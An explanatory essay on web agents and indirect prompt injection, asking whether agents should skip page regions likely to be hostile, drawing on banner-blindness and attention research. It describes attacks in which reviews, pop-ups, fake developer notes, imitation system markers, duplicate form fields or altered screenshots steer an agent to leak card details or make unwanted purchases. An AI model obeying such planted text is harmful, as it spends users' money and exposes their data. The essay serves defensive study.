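# Should web agents learn to ignore page regions that are likely to be hostile?

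## Web agents and the hostile text they meet on ordinary pages

A web agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages, clicking, typing and navigating. People use web agents to shop, fill in forms, book travel and look things up. Strangers write much of the text an agent reads, and some of them put instructions on a page in the hope that the agent will follow those instead of the user's.

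*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a simple case. Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow from an online shop. The shop is honest, but a customer called Eve has posted a review of the bow that tells any AI agent reading it to reply with the user's credit card details. Alice's agent has to read the reviews to find the best-reviewed bow. If it treats Eve's instruction as part of its task, it posts Alice's card number where Eve can read it. Eve can carry out this attack using only the shop's review form, without breaking into the shop or Alice's computer.

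*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested a shopping agent in *WebShop*, a simulated store with roughly 1.2 million products copied from real listings. The store has no reviews, so the researchers generated some with a language model. They then picked one of the target product's reviews at random and added a hostile instruction to the end of it, meant to stop the agent from buying that product. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a subtler attempt from a public competition. The user wanted a single pack of coffee, but a note on the product page, posing as a message from a developer, claimed that the page's code had mixed up the pack sizes. It told the agent to choose the three-pack and not to mention the change.

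### Browser agents in late 2026

Agents with this kind of access are now consumer products. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension can view the page the user is on, click links, type and fill out forms, using the user's existing logins. It can also now act without asking for approval at each step, although a separate safety check reviews each action first.

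OpenAI has moved browsing into ChatGPT. It introduced a browser inside the desktop app and an updated extension for Chrome's sidebar in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), and set August 9, 2026 as the closing date for Atlas, its separate browser, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. In ChatGPT's Work mode, the agent can send messages, fill in forms and download files in the user's open Chrome tabs, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. OpenAI also sells "dots", assistants that keep working without a fresh request each time, and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a price cut on a TV the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the store's price-match policy and starts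 a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

Google's equivalent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. Dsilva (2026), in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, announced it for paying subscribers on Android phones in the United States, with examples such as booking parking or updating a recurring order. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before some sensitive tasks. Google's assistant Gemini Spark can also use auto browse with the user's logged-in accounts, if the user permits it (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). Perplexity, a smaller company, has an agent in its Comet browser, but using it to control the browser now requires paid credits, as Cubbins (2026) reported in September in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers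 another huge reason*.

The logins matter most for security because an agent with access to Alice's accounts can spend her money and write to her contacts. An agent that only summarises pages can still do harm by passing on a false summary.

### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

A web agent works in a loop. Software captures the current state of the page and passes it to the model as an observation. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out in the browser and captures the page again. BrowserGym, the research framework that Villa and Tan use, gives each element on the page an identifier, so an action can be as simple as "click element 42" or "fill element 17 with this text". Anything that appears after the capture doesn't reach the model until the next turn. Buying a bow for Alice might take a dozen turns, through a search, a page of results, a product page, its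 reviews and the cart. Each turn can bring in more text from people she has never met.

A web agent can observe a page through its Document Object Model (DOM), its accessibility tree or a screenshot. The DOM is the tree of elements from which a browser builds the page. A review, for example, sits inside a list of reviews, which sits inside the product page. The DOM is long and detailed, and it includes material that visitors never see, such as the names developers give to page elements and the comments they leave in the code. The accessibility tree is a shorter text version of the page's structure that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It keeps the headings, links, buttons and their labels but drops most of the code. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. Of the three, it shows most directly where a thing sits, how large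 it is and whether it looks like an advertisement.

Commercial agents use both page text and screenshots. Anthropic says that Claude in Chrome requests one browser permission for reading page text and another for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. OpenAI's documentation for its own Chrome agent lists both page text and screenshots among the content that can enter the model's context.

The attacks an agent encounters depend partly on how it reads the page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched a large sample of the public web for planted instructions and found about 70% of them in places that a browser does not display, including page metadata and code comments. An agent working only from screenshots would not see those, but it can be attacked through the image itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, describe an earlier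 attack, WebInject, that changes the colours of a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to steer a model that reads the screenshot.

The format of a page also seems to affect how a model responds to its text. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained planted instructions and were presented in four formats. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when the format reduced the page to plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Summarising is easier to defend than shopping because the model has nothing to click, but the result suggests that models already make some use of where a sentence appears on a page.

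### One page, several authors

A web page is made up of regions, or parts with their own function, such as the main column, the sidebar, an ad slot, the comment section or a pop-up. Their content may come from the site's owner, a user, an outside seller or an advertiser. From here on, authorship means which of these supplied a piece of content. Villa and Tan sort page content in nearly the same way, but put advertisements in a wider class of external material.

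| Author | Typical content on a shop's page |
|---|---|
| Site's owner | Menus, account settings, purchase buttons |
| Users | Reviews, ratings, comments |
| Outside sellers | Marketplace listings |
| Advertisers and other outside services | Banner ads, sponsored placements, embedded social media posts |

Where text appears on a page often indicates who wrote it, but not always. On a marketplace, an outside seller may have written the product description in the main column, the part of the page a shopper trusts most. A user's chosen display name can appear in the site's own menus, and a sponsored placement may appear among ordinary search results.

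Web pages commonly mix the site's own content with content from others. Villa and Tan took 5,664 real pages, half from popular websites and half from recordings of people carrying out tasks online. They had a language model label the author of each element, using a prompt they had tuned against pages they checked by hand, so the counts are approximate. They found 90,408 pieces of content from users, outside sellers or external services, an average of 16 per page. The pages from recorded tasks averaged about 23, against 9 for the others. This suggests that the pages where people carry out tasks, which are also where an agent will spend its time, carry more of other people's writing.

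Browsers have long had to handle pages with content from several authors. Since the 2000s, attackers have slipped malicious code into comments and profiles on honest sites, a technique known as cross-site scripting. Sites respond by stripping code from what users submit, and browsers can confine an advertisement's code to a sealed frame. Neither measure helps Alice, because Eve's review is an English sentence with no code in it, and the shop's filters are right to let English sentences through. Villa and Tan call the new problem "cross-site prompting" to highlight the parallel with cross-site scripting. They also point out that the same click command might buy the bow, answer Eve's review or open an advertisement, depending on which element it lands on, so a general rule about clicking cannot distinguish these actions.

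### Indirect prompt injection

Eve's method is known as indirect prompt injection, which means placing text or an image in content an AI reads to make the AI follow the attacker instead of the user. A "prompt" is the input a language model receives, and the injection is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces the concept to work by Greshake and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, and notes that an attacker only needs to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record. On the web, Anthropic counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible route.

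*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent. Its content is supposed to be information, but part of it acts as a command. The attacker usually controls only that part, and the agent may need the rest.

A human shopper would see at once that Eve's review has no authority to give orders, but a language model has no built-in way to recognize this. It receives the developer's instructions, Alice's request and the contents of the shop's page as one long sequence of text, and produces a continuation. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the lack of any reliable mechanism for keeping instructions and data apart. Developers can put labels around the page content and train the model to treat whatever is inside as untrusted,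 but the labels are also text, and the model still has to interpret them correctly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which one entry exploited this by wrapping a planted instruction in imitation system markers, so that it looked like a message from the agent's own software.

A developer also cannot simply tell the agent to ignore every instruction on a page, because the agent has to follow some of them to buy anything, such as entering a postcode, choosing a size or accepting the terms. Some attacks contain no explicit instruction to ignore. Wang and colleagues list attacks through pop-ups, forms, comments, emails and chat messages. In the form attack, the attacker can add a duplicate of a genuine field, and the agent types the user's personal details into it.

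The boundary of the concept is therefore somewhat unclear. Suppose Eve's review gives no orders but falsely says that a rival bow is better made. Villa and Tan treat this as an old problem for the shop's moderators, since fake reviews misled people long before they misled agents. But *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, includes injected reviews that recommend a particular product, and counts the attack as successful if the agent buys it. Both positions are defensible. Alice ends up with the wrong bow either way, but an agent that uses reviews to compare products is supposed to be influenced by them, and no rule about obeying the user will help it identify the false ones.

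Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main web sample, though injections were rare relative to the sample's size. Contributors such as sellers and people posting job advertisements accounted for 17.6%, and users commenting on forums, blogs or social media for 1.8%. Many of the instructions are meant to keep AI systems from copying a site's content or to expose automated visitors, rather than to steal from shoppers. The percentages are not weighted by harm, and one operator can repeat a single instruction across thousands of pages. Still, they are evidence against assuming that text from a site's owner is always safe for an agent to follow.

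### Measuring attacks and useful work

Two measures are common in research on web agents. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The task success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent does what the user asked. Villa and Tan report both for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and tested on WebArena, a set of realistic sites that includes a shop and a forum. Without an attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks. When a pop-up offered a fake shortcut, the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time and the agent completed 11.2% of its tasks. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent can ignore the pop-up and still fail the task, and this agent often failed even without an attack.

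An attack success rate means little without a definition of success. Villa and Tan count any interaction with the malicious content, even a single click. *Who Pays the Price?* counts an attack using product-recommending reviews as successful only if the agent buys the exact product the attacker named. The choice of attacks matters just as much. Anthropic retired one of its tests after no attack in it succeeded against its newer models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the later Claude Opus 5, without additional safeguards. With the company's extra checks on page content and the agent's actions, the rate was zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.

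In some trials, Anthropic notes, the hostile text never reached the model because the agent's path through the site did not lead to it. People get a similar protection from banner blindness, the habit of overlooking parts of a page that look like advertising or sit where advertising usually sits. An agent with the same habit might have a lower attack success rate, but it might also complete fewer tasks, since Eve's review sits among the reviews that Alice asked her agent to read. Should web agents learn to skip parts of a page as people do, and if so, which parts?

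## How people learn to ignore parts of a web page

In 1998 Benway and Lane found that people searching a website for a particular item often missed the link to it when a designer had put the link in a big, bright banner to make it prominent. This contradicted the assumption of web designers in the 1990s that people would notice whatever was large and colourful on a page. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman discussed the result in *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design* (1999) and remarked that hardly anyone noticed that the banner held what they were looking for.

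*Perceptual Load Effect on Target Detection in Banner Blindness* (Gorbatova, Anufriev and Gorbunova, 2020) gives figures for Benway's experiments that suggest a milder effect. Participants looked for 24 pieces of information on a site with a red rectangular banner, knowing that some might be missing. They found 94% of the items in the body of the page and 58% of those in the banner. "Blindness" is therefore too strong a word, but the gap is large given that people were looking for the information.

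Benway (1998) reports that people missed banners near the top of the page more often than banners lower down. The higher banners were also farther from the page's other links, so height may not be the cause. Benway's thesis, also called *Banner blindness*, favours distance as the explanation. People looking for something specific seemed to concentrate on the part of the page with the most links and to miss distinctive items outside it. But making the banner look more like part of the menu helped only slightly.

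The thesis also shows that people overlook plain-text banners, including small ones that look nothing like ads. Animating the graphical banners made no difference. Bright colour failed to draw attention outside the area people were already searching, but when Benway gave one item in a list of search results a brightly coloured background, people chose that item more often and more quickly.

### What people see of the banners they avoid

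A person who misses a link in a banner may never have looked at it, or may have looked, taken it for an advertisement and moved on. Burke, Hornof and colleagues, in *High-Cost Banner Blindness* (2005), measured how often people look at banners, using an eye tracker, which records where on the screen a person is looking. They asked 24 students to find headlines on pages modelled on news sites. In half of the trials, the students knew the exact wording of the headline. In the other half, they read the first sentence or two of the article and had to work out its headline. Each page had two banners, one at the top and one in a random row among the headlines. Both were animated advertisements, still versions of advertisements or plain grey rectangles. The students earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and the bonus shrank by a cent per second.

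The students looked at a banner in 11.7% of trials. The rates for grey rectangles (8.8%), still ads (13.0%) and animated ads (13.2%) did not differ significantly. About 70% of these looks came with the first eye movement of the trial, and roughly half of those began before the banner had appeared, so many were probably accidents. When the students knew the exact wording to search for, they looked at the top banner in 10 trials, compared with 58 for the banner that kept changing rows. They had apparently learned where the top banner would be and avoided it. This difference disappeared in the harder search.

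The advertisements still slowed people down when they searched for exact wording. An average search took 2.04 seconds with grey banners, 2.17 seconds with still ads and 2.19 seconds with animated ads. The students hardly looked at the ads more than at the grey rectangles, so Burke and colleagues suggest that they took in some of the graphics through peripheral vision. In the harder search, which took about six seconds, the researchers found no reliable difference. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 12 adults searching for single words, also found no significant effect on search time, although participants rated the task as more work when the banners contained flashing text. The effect of a banner is therefore small and depends on the task, but people do not shut a banner out completely by not looking at it.

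The students remembered almost nothing from the banners. In a surprise test afterwards, they said they recognised 20.1% of the banners they had been shown and 20.2% of banners that had never appeared. They were mostly guessing, though a more detailed analysis found a slight memory for the still ads.

Bayles (2000), in *Just How 'Blind' Are We to Advertising Banners on the Web?*, got a very different result. Thirty-five students carried out search tasks on two pages, each with one advertisement near the middle. Afterwards, about half recalled something in the place where the ad had been. When they were then shown a set of banners, all of them picked out at least one of the two advertisers, and 74% picked out both. These students had more opportunity to notice the ads than Burke's did, because they spent about five minutes exploring each page and then completed four tasks with the ad in view.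 Many also already knew the advertisers, eBay and Amazon, and Bayles does not report how often people chose ads they had not seen, which Burke's results show is important. Even so, guessing is unlikely to explain why about half of the participants recalled an ad without any prompt. This suggests that people do notice banners if they spend long enough on one page.

### Does position matter more than appearance?

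Advertisements usually have both a recognisable look and a regular place on the page, so it's hard to tell from ordinary browsing which one people are responding to. Owens, Chaparro and Palmer at Wichita State University tried to separate the two. They began with *Text Advertising Blindness* (2011), which tested whether people ignore plain-text ads as they ignore graphical banners. They built a 29-page site about travel to Hawaii, with two text ads above the main text and a list of five or six to its right. Twenty-five people had up to 105 seconds to find each of 16 pieces of information, half of which were in the main text and half in the ads.

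Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014), in *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness*, repeated the test with 54 students, each of whom used one of two versions of the site. The only difference was that the standard version had the navigation menu on the left and the side ads on the right, while the other version swapped them. Both versions had the words "Sponsored Links" at the bottom of each block of ads. The table gives the share of searches that succeeded in each experiment, with the 2014 figures averaged over both versions.

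| Where the answer was | *Text Advertising Blindness* (25 people) | Owens and colleagues (54 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 82% | 88% |
| Ads above the main text | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Ads at the side | 36.8% | 37% |

The researchers concluded that position and appearance both contribute to people ignoring ads. If only position mattered, moving the side ads to the left should have made them easier to find. If only appearance mattered, the move should have made little difference. People using the swapped version did worse overall, succeeding in 53.5% of searches against 67% with the standard version. They also got no better at finding answers in the side ads as the session went on, while people using the standard version were significantly more successful on their last search for a side ad than on their first two.

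Eye tracking showed that, on the home page, people using the swapped version looked at the side ads more often than people using the standard version, presumably because they expected to find the menu there. The difference was largest in the second practice task, the first that required the menu. People using the swapped version averaged 17 fixations (pauses of the eye) on the side ads, about twice as many as the other group. By the third task, both groups made about three fixations on the ads and looked at the menu more than at the ads. Owens and colleagues estimate that this adjustment took about four page views, or 90 seconds.

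Some of the old habit remained, because over the whole session people using the swapped version were still more likely to look at the left-hand ads when the home page appeared. But on the pages that contained the answers, they looked at the side ads less often than people using the standard version. People seem to have used position to decide where to look first, and appearance, or what they had just learned about the site, to decide whether to keep looking there.

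The experiment also put the menu on the right, where ads usually appear, and people found it within a minute and a half. They never learned to search the ads on the left in the same way, although those ads held the answers to four of the 18 main tasks. People may find it harder to stop ignoring things that look like ads than to stop ignoring the place where ads usually appear. The difference could also come from practice, because people needed the menu far more often than the ads. Anyone who skips a region also gets no evidence that it has become useful, so a mistaken expectation can last.

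In the earlier experiment, 24 of the 25 participants said afterwards that the right side of the page had contained advertising, but only 12 said the same of the ads above the main text. Most of the others had taken those ads for links related to the page and tended to look at them first, whereas people who recognised them as ads started with the main text. Everyone saw the same ads in the same place, so the difference was in how people had classified them.

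These results come from students using a single website with text ads. Participants also found the swapped layout harder to use, rating its mental effort at 74 on a 150-point scale, compared with 61 for the standard layout. Some of the drop in success may therefore reflect general confusion rather than anything specific to advertising.

### The effect of the task

People notice more advertising when they aren't looking for anything in particular. Burke and colleagues describe an experiment by Pagendarm and Schaumburg (2001), who gave two groups the same 55-page website with 16 animated ads. One group browsed freely, and the other searched for answers to a list of questions. The browsers remembered 3 to 17 times as many ads as the searchers, depending on which detail of the ads was tested, but still only one or two ads each.

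Simonetti and Bigne, in *Does banner advertising still capture attention?*, found a similar pattern with ads placed between the paragraphs of an article, where readers have to scroll past them. One hundred people in Spain read a sports story, expecting to answer questions about it afterwards. They then saw the page again and chose one thing to click on. The three ads took up 10% of the content area. Participants looked at them for 5.5% of the time while reading and 11.9% while deciding what to click. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so part of the increase may come from having already read the article. Most participants (93%) still looked at all three ads at least briefly.

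A web agent nearly always has a task, so people who are searching for something are a better comparison for it than people who are browsing. Alice might notice an advertisement for arrows while browsing a shop but miss it while looking for the best-reviewed bow.

According to psychologist Nilli Lavie's perceptual load theory, people process irrelevant things only when their main task leaves some attention to spare, so a more crowded page should make them ignore advertising more. Gorbatova and colleagues tested this in two online experiments based on a real clothing shop. Participants searched for a particular T-shirt among either four or nine, and on the sixth and last search a banner appeared at the right of the page. In the first experiment, only one of 143 people mentioned the banner when asked to describe what had changed. In the second, the researchers moved the banner closer to the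 centre by 15% of the screen's width, and 23 of 373 people mentioned it.

The number of T-shirts made no significant difference in either experiment. This is weak evidence against the theory, because so few people noticed the banner in any condition that a real effect would have been hard to detect. The researchers also acknowledge that four and nine items may not differ enough in difficulty. Moving the banner did have a statistically significant effect, which agrees with Benway's finding that people more often miss things that are farther from the area they are searching.

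### Ignoring advertisements on a phone

On a desktop, a person can ignore the right-hand side of the screen and still read the article. A phone screen is too narrow for that, and ads usually sit between paragraphs. Schmidt and Maier, in *Interactive Ad Avoidance on Mobile Phones* (2022), propose that phone users avoid an ad in three steps. They notice it as it enters at the bottom of the screen and recognise it as an ad. They then scroll until it is out of the way near the top, and keep reading with the ad still partly visible.

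Schmidt and Maier first asked 37 people to read news articles on a phone while wearing eye-tracking glasses, and excluded six because of technical problems. The ads were mostly near the top or bottom edge of the screen, while people looked mostly at a band centred about a quarter of the way down. A second experiment, with usable data from 288 people, compared phones with desktop computers by recording which part of the page was on screen. On phones the ads were again mostly near the edges, but on desktops they were most often in the centre. Phone users had the ads on screen for less time and recognised 61% of them afterwards, compared with 67% for desktop users. Schmidt and Maier estimate that people avoided 43% to 46% of the phone ads.

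This estimate relies on where the ads were, which is an imperfect guide to what people were avoiding. Someone reading the paragraph below an ad will scroll the ad towards the top of the screen whether or not they mean to avoid it, and the second experiment did not track eye movements. The first of the three steps is the most relevant to web agents. When an ad can appear anywhere in an article, its position is a weak clue that it is an ad, so the reader has to look at it briefly to recognize it.

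### How the habit forms

Norman's explanation was that people have a schema, a learned picture of how a kind of thing is normally arranged. Someone searching for lost glasses checks the floor and cabinet tops but not the ceiling. Similarly, someone who wants a link looks for things that resemble lists of links, and a large banner doesn't. Norman stressed that this theory was untested, and suspected that people saw the banner but scrolled past it. Burke's eye-tracking results suggest that people often don't look directly at the banner, which is compatible with the rest of Norman's account.

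*Text Advertising Blindness* describes how Grier, Kortum and Miller turned a similar idea into a sequence of steps in 2007. People start with an expected-location search, checking where experience suggests the answer will be. If that fails, they use rules of thumb. They try the top left of the main content, then items of medium prominence, skipping both very faint items and very bright ones that resemble ads. They also look near information similar to what they want. If these rules fail too, they go through the main content item by item, and then move on to other areas. Most searches end before the last step because the person has found the answer or given up. This fits the 2011 experiment, in which people reached the side ads last whether or not their search succeeded.

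A region's position or appearance can create an expectation, before anyone reads it, about how useful or hostile its content is. Such an expectation can be called a layout prior. People's layout priors change with the conventions of the web. Owens and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which participants expected ads at the top of the page. By 2006, another group was just as likely to expect them on the right.

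People can adjust to a single unusual site much faster than that. In a 2003 experiment by McCarthy, Sasse and Riegelsberger, which Owens and colleagues also describe, people were slower to find a menu on the right side of the page, but only on the first task. People therefore seem to keep a general expectation about websites and quickly adjust it for the site in front of them. The 2014 experiment suggests that the general expectation still influences their first glance after they adjust.

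### Learned suppression in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this learning using displays of coloured shapes. In a typical experiment, a person has to find one shape among several, such as a circle among other shapes. On many trials, one of the other shapes has a conspicuous colour that is irrelevant to the task but tends to draw attention and slow the person down. The experimenter places this distractor in one location more often than in any other. The review *Visual Selection* points out that psychologists already knew that people learn where targets tend to appear. The newer finding is that people also learn where distractors tend to appear.

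After some practice, people respond faster and more accurately when the distractor is in its usual place than when it is somewhere else. Wang and Theeuwes (2018) found in *Statistical regularities modulate attentional capture independent of search strategy* that the distractor's usual location matters even when people are looking for a specific shape, a search that should already let them ignore irrelevant colours. Failing and Theeuwes (2019), in *More capture, more suppression*, describe the learning as implicit, meaning that people pick up the pattern without trying to, and found that people suppress a location more strongly when its usual distractor is more conspicuous.

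Wang, Samara and Theeuwes (2019), in *Statistical regularities bias overt attention*, used an eye tracker to test whether people look at the distractor less often or only turn away from it more quickly. Fewer eye movements landed on the usual distractor location than on any other. *Proactively location-based suppression elicited by statistical learning* added trials that measured how people spread their attention across the display. People paid less attention to the usual distractor location than to others, which the researchers interpret as suppression that is already in place before the display appears. Ivanov and Theeuwes (2020), in *Distractor suppression leads to reduced flanker interference*, replicated the basic effect online. Some of their distractors suggested the wrong response to the target, and people made fewer errors when these were in the usual location.

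But suppression applies to the whole location, so people also become worse at finding the target there. *Spatial suppression due to statistical regularities is driven by distractor suppression* reports this effect even in an experiment where the target was equally likely to appear in every location, so participants had no reason to expect fewer targets in the suppressed one. They also became worse at finding targets in nearby locations, though to a lesser degree. Searchers who overlook an answer in an advertising slot may do so for a similar reason.

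That connection is plausible but indirect. The experiments use shapes on a blank background, with no words, labels or advertisers. Theeuwes also co-wrote much of the research. According to *Statistical distractor learning modulates perceptual sensitivity*, researchers still disagree about whether conspicuous things capture attention automatically, although many now accept that people learn from regularities in where distractors appear. The laboratory work shows that people can learn to suppress a location from repetition alone, but on a real page they can also use the ad's appearance and their knowledge of other websites.

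### Expecting little of use

People in these experiments had no reason to fear the advertisements, which contained no threats or scams. A participant who looked at one lost at most a little time or, in Burke's experiments, about a cent of bonus. Benway and Owens even put correct answers in the banners. People expect advertising regions to contain little of use. In a 2008 study by Cooke, cited in *Text Advertising Blindness*, participants described their thoughts as they searched and said they hadn't looked at the right side of the page because they expected it to hold irrelevant material such as advertising.

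People look at advertising more when it seems likely to help them. The same paper describes an experiment by Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell (2010) with pages of search results. When the ads above the results matched the search, people paid more attention to those ads and less to the results. For ads to the right of the results, relevance made no difference. People seem to have stopped checking that side of the page closely enough to notice when its ads became relevant.

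A page region's usefulness does not always indicate whether it is dangerous. A footer, for example, is rarely useful to a shopper and rarely hostile. Reviews are useful to anyone comparing bows, so banner blindness would not keep Alice from reading Eve's. Banner blindness protects people from hostile text only when that text appears where they already expect to find nothing useful. It can also work against them when they overlook a security warning or read an advertisement disguised as an article.

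People would also find it harder to learn about danger from experience. They see irrelevant advertising often, and it gets in their way, so they have many chances to learn where it appears. Hostile text is much rarer, and a well-written example need not get in the way at all. Someone who reads Eve's review as an ordinary opinion of a bow learns nothing that would make them more careful with the next hostile review.

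## What it means for an agent to ignore a region

A person can ignore an advertisement by never looking at it, or by reading it and deciding not to click. Everyday speech uses the same word for both, but an agent that copied one would behave very differently from an agent that copied the other. For a web agent, ignoring a region can mean four things:

- The model does not take the region in. For example, the agent reads an outline of the page, opens the reviews and never opens the sidebar.
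- The model takes the region in but gives it less weight than the rest of the page.
- The model reads the region in full but does not obey any instructions in it.
- Software removes the region before the model sees the page.

### Blocking a message or turning it down

Psychologists have long argued about whether people block out what they ignore or only weaken it. The classic experiments used speech. Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958) describes one in which listeners looked at a sheet of numbered sections, each containing a symbol, while two voices simultaneously asked different questions, such as "Is there a cross in section two?" Listeners had to answer only one voice, and they did better if they learned which one before the questions began rather than afterwards. The same sounds reached their ears either way, so the difficulty had to come from what the brain did with them.

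Broadbent concluded that the nervous system acts to some extent as a single channel with limited capacity, and that a filter controls what enters it. The filter selects sounds that share a physical feature, such as loudness, pitch or location. Other sounds can be held for a few seconds in a temporary store, in case the listener switches to them. The review *Defining the Role of Attention in Hierarchical Auditory Processing* describes this filter as all or nothing, because the brain does not work out the meaning of blocked sounds.

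Moray (1959), in *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, found strong support for such a barrier. Participants heard a different message in each ear and repeated one aloud. They could report none of the other message's content. A recognition test showed no sign that they remembered even a short list of simple words played many times in the ignored ear.

But some people do notice their own name in the ignored message. *Examining the Auditory Selective Attention Switch* puts the share at around 30%, and FORRT's *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, a record of replication attempts, lists a successful one by Röer and Cowan in 2021, in which names captured attention but unexpected words did not. A filter that responds only to pitch and location could not pick out a name. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) raised a similar objection, citing experiments in which people who had grown used to words with similar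 meanings reacted again to a word with a different meaning. Broadbent's theory could explain this only if something at or before the filter could recognise meaning. Deutsch and Deutsch proposed instead that the brain analyses everything for meaning and selects afterwards.

Treisman (1960), in *Contextual Cues in Selective Listening*, suggested a compromise, now known as attenuation theory. Participants repeated a passage they heard in one ear while a different passage played in the other. Partway through, the passages swapped ears. Participants occasionally followed their passage into the wrong ear for a word or two before returning to the correct one, and did so more often when the words were easier to predict from what came before. Treisman proposed that the filter raises the threshold for ignored sounds without blocking them completely, so a word the listener already expects can still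 get through.

Broadbent later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984) that his model should give way to "a different kind of simplistic conceptual framework". The two theories are still useful for describing agents, whether or not they describe the brain accurately.

### What an agent can block

A language model processes all the text in its input. It can learn to give some of that text very little weight, but this only attenuates the text. Treisman's results suggest how attenuation might fail. Words that fit what the listener is already following are the most likely to get past a raised threshold. An attacker who knows that Alice's agent is looking for a bow can therefore write a hostile advertisement about bows.

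A region is completely blocked only if its text is kept out of the model's input. The agent can do this itself by choosing which parts of a page to open, and it can revise that choice if, for example, the reviews it needs are in an unexpected place. Separate software can also remove the region, which is usually called masking, and may leave a labelled placeholder where the region was. A hostile page then cannot get the model to read the region, but the model also cannot correct the software's mistakes.

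People already mask page regions with ad blockers, which can remove the wrong things. Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) tested an Adblock Plus feature that lets through ads it classes as acceptable. Users of the feature saw 13.6% more problematic ads than people with no ad blocker.

Reading without obeying depends on a judgement about authority and has no close equivalent in either theory of attention. An agent with this ability would consider Eve's opinion of the bow but refuse the instruction to post Alice's card number, although both are in the same review. It would lose none of the page's information, but it would have no protection if its judgement failed, whereas a model cannot obey text it never received.

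In Broadbent's theory, people need a filter because they cannot process everything at once. An agent can read a whole shop page in seconds. Longer inputs do cost more, but saving effort is a weaker reason for an agent to skip things than for a person, so the main reason has to be security.

### What can decide which regions to ignore

An agent could use four cues to decide what to ignore: a region's position, its appearance, its relevance to the task and its authorship.

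Position is easy to use because the agent doesn't have to read the region first. Norman, in Internetworking, compares banner blindness to how a reader absorbed in a novel doesn't notice the page numbers. But position only helps where there is a layout. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studied advertising in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. It confirmed 101,363 addresses where such tools were running and measured the advertisements in the results they returned. Those results reach the model as text or data, with no sidebar or banner slot.

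An agent can decide which regions to ignore by their appearance, including size, colour, borders and labels such as "Sponsored". This works when advertisers follow conventions, but they often have reasons not to. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites research showing that people often struggle to tell Google's search ads from ordinary results because the labels are unclear, and click on ads by mistake. *Ads for Agents* similarly reports that users often fail to recognise ads in chatbot answers, even when the answers disclose them.

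Relevance is harder to judge without reading, and it can also work in the attacker's favour. In an example from *ScamWorld* (2026), a search for a "rolling tv on wheels" returned a sponsored listing in the top position. Anyone searching for such a television would have considered the listing highly relevant, but it led to a shop posing as the supermarket chain ALDI, which does not sell one. The shop displayed invented trust seals and counters suggesting that stock was running out.

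Authorship is the cue most closely connected to authority. Alice's agent works for Alice, so neither a reviewer nor an advertiser has any right to direct it. Google similarly encourages the public to verify who an advertiser is in Courington's *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (2026). But an advertiser's identity does not show that an ad is honest, and companies that sell ad space do not reliably keep dishonest ads out. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University collected 188,000 software ads from Google's public archive and built a tool to find deceptive ones. According to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported*, ads reported to Google and the websites behind them may stay up.

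### A pop-up, a recall notice and a review

The cues often conflict. Suppose Alice's agent encounters a pop-up covering the shop's page, then an advertising slot with a notice that the maker has recalled a bow because its limbs can snap, and finally Eve's review.

| Region | Position and appearance | Relevance to buying a bow | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up over the page | Often resembles an ad, but blocks the page | Unclear until the agent reads it | Site's owner or an advertiser |
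| Recall notice in an ad slot | Resembles an ad | High if Alice wants that bow | The maker, as a paying advertiser |
| Eve's review | Resembles ordinary content | High, because Alice asked for the best-reviewed bow | A stranger |

The agent cannot simply ignore the pop-up, because a click meant for the purchase button may land on it instead. The agent has to find out how to close it. Using software to delete all pop-ups would remove some that ask for an age check or a delivery country, which the shop needs before it will sell anything. Attackers exploit this uncertainty by inventing requirements. For example, they may tell a visitor to a video site that the video will not play without a new version of Flash Player, and the visitor then downloads malware. The agent has to read enough of a pop-up to close it or meet a genuine requirement, without accepting every requirement.

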